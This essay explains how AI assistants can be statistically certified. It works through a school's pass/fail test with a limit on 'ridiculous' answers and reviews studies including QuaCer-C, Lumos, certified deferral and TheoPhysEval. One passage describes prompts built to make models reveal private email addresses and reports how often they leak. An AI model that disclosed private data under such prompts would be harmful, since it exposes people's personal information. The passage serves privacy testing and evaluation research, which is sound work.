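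The program that marks the sums needs a rule for telling a ridiculous answer from a merely wrong one. The school might call a result ridiculous if it is more than ten times too large or too small. In chemistry and law, the vendor can lose the certificate over a single ridiculous answer, so there will be pressure to reconsider that judgment. The plan therefore requires a second expert to confirm each one, without knowing how many others there have been.

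Under these bounds, the assistant passes if it gives no ridiculous answers and its weighted average is at least 0.818. It fails if it gives eight or more ridiculous answers, or if its average is about 0.780 or lower. Any other result is inconclusive.

Before paying for the test, the school and the vendor can calculate how often each verdict will occur. The table is for a system whose average is well above the passing grade.

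| True rate of ridiculous answers | Meets the limit? | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Yes | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | Yes | 22% | 78% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 | No | 0.2% | 74% | 26% |
| 1 in 200 | No | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

The test rarely gives a wrong verdict, but it often gives none, even for an assistant twice as good as the school requires.

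### The certificate

The assistant in the running example passes, and its certificate could read:

> The version of the assistant frozen on 1 November 2026 meets the school's criterion. Over the school's scope, which is 60% arithmetic, 30% chemistry and 10% law, its average score is at least 0.8, and it gives a ridiculous answer to at most one question in 1,000. This verdict is based on 3,000 questions drawn at random from that scope, on which the assistant averaged 0.885 and the graders found no ridiculous answers. A system that does not meet the criterion passes this test at most 5% of the time. The certificate does not cover later versions, other mixes of subjects, or law on its own, where the assistant averaged 0.60. It relies on the graders' judgement of what is ridiculous, and it assumes that the assistant answers pupils' questions the same way it answers test questions.

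The school should not shorten the sentence about 5% to "We are 95% sure that this assistant qualifies", because that probability also depends on how many bad systems apply. The certificate avoids the disputed word "understands", though a school that accepts the 2024 definition may add it.

### One ridiculous answer

Suppose one of the 300 law answers had been ridiculous and everything else had stayed the same. The average would drop by about 0.0002, which is too little to matter. But the upper bound on the rate of ridiculous answers would rise from 0.000998 to 0.00158, above the school's limit of 0.001, so the assistant could no longer pass. It would not fail either, because the lower bound would be only 0.0000084, well below the limit.

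The verdict is then undecided, and the plan allows no further testing. If the school ran a second full test at the same level anyway, the chance of certifying a bad assistant in at least one of the two tests could reach 9.75%. The plan with two looks would have let the test continue, but the school would have had to choose it before the test began.

The school may reasonably decline to buy an assistant it could not certify, but it should not tell other schools that the assistant failed, because the result can be undecided even for a very good assistant.

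### Certificates for answering from a text

Researchers have published certificates of this general kind for language models since 2024. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) certifies how well a model answers questions from text supplied in the prompt. The method, first called QuaCer-C and later LLMCert-C, starts from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things such as drugs and diseases and whose links are relations such as "treats".

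A program picks a random part of the graph, usually a path, and turns it into a question that the model can answer by following the links. The prompt includes a passage about each node and a list of possible answers. In a harder setting, the program also shuffles the passages and adds distractors, which are passages about neighbouring nodes that the model might follow by mistake.

Each certificate covers one family of questions. The general-knowledge graph, Wikidata5m, supplies 50 families, each made up of questions that follow paths of two to five nodes from a fixed starting node. The medical graph, PrimeKG, supplies nine, each with fixed relations, such as "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?" For each family, the tester draws 250 questions and computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that the model answers correctly. The table gives the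 average intervals for three of the models.

| Model | General knowledge, plain | General knowledge, with distractors | Medicine, plain | Medicine, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 |

With a passing grade of 0.8, GPT-4o would pass in medicine and fail on general knowledge with distractors. As the school's pools showed, an average of separate bounds does not have a 95% guarantee for every method, but with this many families the average is probably cautious.

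Chaudhary and colleagues also gave each model a conventional test of 50 fixed questions per family, without shuffling or distractors. The conventional scores approached or exceeded the upper certified bounds, which they suggest shows that benchmarks inflate performance. Their figures support the narrower conclusion that most of the difference comes from a harder scope, not from better statistics. In 25 of 26 comparisons, the conventional score lies within the interval for plain random questions, and scores on random questions fell well below the conventional score only when the prompts contained distractors. This is still a good reason to specify the scope carefully, since pupils also paste irrelevant text into their questions.

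The conference version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), describes the claim more modestly, as certifying reading comprehension. This is closer to what the questions test, because the prompt already contains the facts.

### Certificates for driving scenes and private data

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turns the approach into a small programming language. The tester writes a program that generates one random prompt and judges the response. The software runs the program independently as many times as the tester asks and computes the bound. For the runs to be independent, the judge must not remember earlier responses or change during the test, so a language model acting as judge needs a new session for every response. People cannot forget the last answer they marked, which is one reason for the school to fix its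 marking scale in writing.

One set of certificates covers models that read images as well as text. A simulator produces random road scenes, and the model answers a question about each, such as whether a right turn is possible. For Qwen2-VL, the 95% interval for the probability of answering that question correctly was 0.78 to 0.88 in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues report a sample of 200 scenes, but their clear-weather accuracy of 83.2% is impossible with 200 scenes, though possible with 250.

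The result for heavy rain is dramatic, but the correct answer to the right-turn question is always yes, so a model that said yes to everything would earn a perfect certificate. The certificates also count all wrong answers alike. In one rainy scene, Qwen2-VL advised against a safe turn because of poor visibility. In another scene, Llava made a more dangerous mistake and said the road was clear when a barrier was directly ahead. Under the 2024 definition, a grader could give the first answer partial credit and the second a zero.

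The other certificates concern private email addresses. Each prompt combines a fragment of a real email with a random prefix designed to make the model reveal an address. For each of 50 random prompts, a separate program computes lower and upper limits on the probability that the model keeps the address private, counting every response the model could generate. *Lumos* then combines these limits with a bound for graded values, using δ/2 for each end of the interval.

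Averaged over ten such tests, the interval for Qwen3 4B ran from 0.52 to 0.76, so the model would reveal an address at least 24% of the time. In the same study, when only one response per prompt was judged, under the model's default settings for choosing words, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99. The two results are compatible because the first describes a system that may produce any response in proportion to its probability, while the second describes one that follows the default settings.

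### Certificates that most models did not get

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) certifies a rule for when a model should answer and when it should pass the question to a person. The model gives each answer a confidence score out of 100. If the score reaches a threshold, the answer stands; otherwise a person takes over. The certificate gives an upper bound on the share of wrong answers among those that stand.

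The study tested 11 small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For each benchmark, the study used 200 questions to choose the threshold and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, with δ = 0.05 divided among the candidate thresholds. Three of the 22 model–benchmark pairs received a certificate with a limit of 20% wrong answers, and none did with a limit of 10%.

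The small sample explains much of this. With 20 candidate thresholds, roughly the average in the study, a model that answered all 200 questions could make at most 24 errors under the 20% limit and eight under the 10% limit. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, correctly answered 91.8% of the science questions in a larger test set, equivalent to about 16 errors in 200. Even with a single threshold fixed in advance, the 10% limit would have allowed only 12 errors.

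Luck also mattered at the 20% limit. On the larger set of science questions, Gemma3-12B scored 89.2% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.9%, but only Qwen2.5-7B received a certificate. Shen treats a refusal to certify as useful information because it returns the decision to a person. That is sensible for a company deciding whether to let a model answer alone, but the refusal would be misleading as a description of Gemma3-12B, because it mostly reflects the size of the sample.

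The certificates also did not transfer. When Shen applied the thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A check of the questions also showed that the correct option came first in all 817 questions in the software's version of TruthfulQA, so a program that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model. A confidence bound would not have revealed this fault, because every question sampled from the pool would have had it.

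A model can meet Shen's limit while answering few questions. On TruthfulQA, the certified rule for Qwen2.5-14B kept 43.6% of the model's answers, and 14.2% of those were wrong, so the model answered about 37% of all the questions correctly on its own. For the average score over the whole benchmark to reach 0.8, each question it passed to a person would have to earn about 0.76. The school might give that much credit for "I don't know" on a hard legal question, but it probably wouldn't on an arithmetic problem.

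None of these certificates would meet the school's criterion, and none is meant to. The table shows what each would need, and how high the error rate could still be if the sample contained no errors.

| Certificate | Questions per certificate | Error rate still possible after a perfect run | What the school's test has and this lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge comprehension (QuaCer-C) | 250 | 1.5% | Passing grade, partial credit, ridiculousness limit, weights for combining the families |
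| Driving scenes (*Lumos*) | 200 | 1.8% | The same |
| Certified deferral | 200 | 3.0% | Minimum average over all questions, partial credit, ridiculousness limit |

These samples are large enough to support the published claims, but a limit of 0.1% on any kind of error would require samples more than ten times larger.

### The verdict of 2024

In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models "can't be said to understand nontrivial domains". They granted that most models did well on narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, but wrote that models always failed on larger or more demanding ones. They offered the ChatGPT session from November 2023 as evidence, calling it typical, but did not run their own test on any model.

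The judgement was plausible at the time. With distractors, GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored below a passing grade of 0.8 on questions whose answers were in the prompt. Two years later, the best models do far better on much harder questions.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists in 11 areas, including fluid flow, particle physics and black holes. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. The problems adapt known techniques to new cases, and each has a definite answer that nobody could guess. Five AI agents attempted them with access to the web and programming tools, and one of these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49.

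If the 50 problems were a random sample from a scope, the exact 95% lower bound on Astra's accuracy would be 0.909, above the school's passing grade of 0.8. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, for a lower bound of 0.826, so it would also pass. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Its upper bound, at the 2.5% level for failing, would be 0.805, which is still above 0.8, so its verdict would be undecided. Two open models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 27 and GLM 5.3 with 21, would fail. Fifty questions are enough to produce all three verdicts on the average score.

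The problems are not a random sample, however. Chandra and colleagues invited experts they knew, which they acknowledge shaped the mix of topics. Quantum field theory has seven problems and particle physics two, partly because it is easier in some fields to devise hard calculations with checkable answers. The researchers asked for the hardest problems the experts could devise and kept those that AI could solve, so the collection was not selected to make the agents look bad. The problems are probably harder than the calculations physicists ordinarily do, in which case the bound is conservative for those calculations. But this argument depends on judgments about physics, and the 5% does not include the chance that they are wrong.

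Each agent also attempted the full set only once with web access and once without. Without the web, Astra solved 46 problems. It failed three that it had solved with the web, wrongly rejecting two of them as impossible. Opus solved 46 under both conditions, though not the same 46. The certificate would therefore have to state whether the agent could use the web, even though the difference between the two conditions could be due to chance.

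The scope would also need a careful name. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and found a question worth asking. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the first proves too hard. The scope of a certificate based on such problems should therefore be "calculations in theoretical physics". An employer who read it as "theoretical physics" would be relying on abilities that the test didn't cover.

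### Whether current models would meet the ridiculousness limit

*TheoPhysEval* marks answers right or wrong, so its scores do not show whether Astra's one failure was ridiculous. The problem asked for a differential equation that produces a given curve. No agent solved it, and its solution depends on a somewhat loose reading of the question, so a fair grader might well give a wrong answer partial credit.

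Either way, the sample would not show whether the system meets the school's limit of 0.1%. If the answer was ridiculous, the rate of ridiculous answers could be anywhere from 0.05% to 9.1%. If it was not, the rate could still be as high as 5.8%, which is 58 times the limit.

A longer test would be cheap to run, but writing its answer key would take a lot of expert time. Running Astra on the 50 problems cost $116, so running it on 2,995 would cost about $7,000. Experts could need up to a day to solve each problem for the answer key, or about 12 working years in total. Their solutions would also need checking. In several cases where Astra's answer had seemed wrong, the experts found errors in their own solutions, and Astra turned out to be right. With a limit of one in 1,000, even a few such errors in the answer key could decide the verdict.

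Larger physics tests exist for easier questions. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems whose results now include 2026 models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% on a test set of 602 questions. If these are treated as a random sample, the lower bound on its accuracy is about 0.88. Astra would fail the ridiculousness limit if three of its roughly 58 wrong answers were ridiculous. Even if none were, the upper bound on its rate of ridiculous answers would be 0.005, five times too high to pass. A test of this size can therefore show that a system fails the limit, but not that it passes. Someone would first have to read the wrong answers, and some of the faults may again lie in the answer key.

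Large samples cost more when the tasks are longer. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. With Astra at its highest setting, the average run took 1.7 hours and cost $27. At that rate, 2,995 runs would cost about $81,000 before grading, and human grading of a research project costs far more than $10.

Two tasks in NIST's new testing programme have enough trials for a certificate. If no answers were ridiculous, the upper bound on the rate of ridiculous answers could be as low as 0.0003 for the 10,000 trials on genetic variants and just under 0.001 for the 3,000 on public safety events. The trials would also have to be a random sample from a stated scope, and graders would have to separate ridiculous answers from ordinary mistakes. The second requirement is easier to meet because experts would need to read only the answers already marked wrong.
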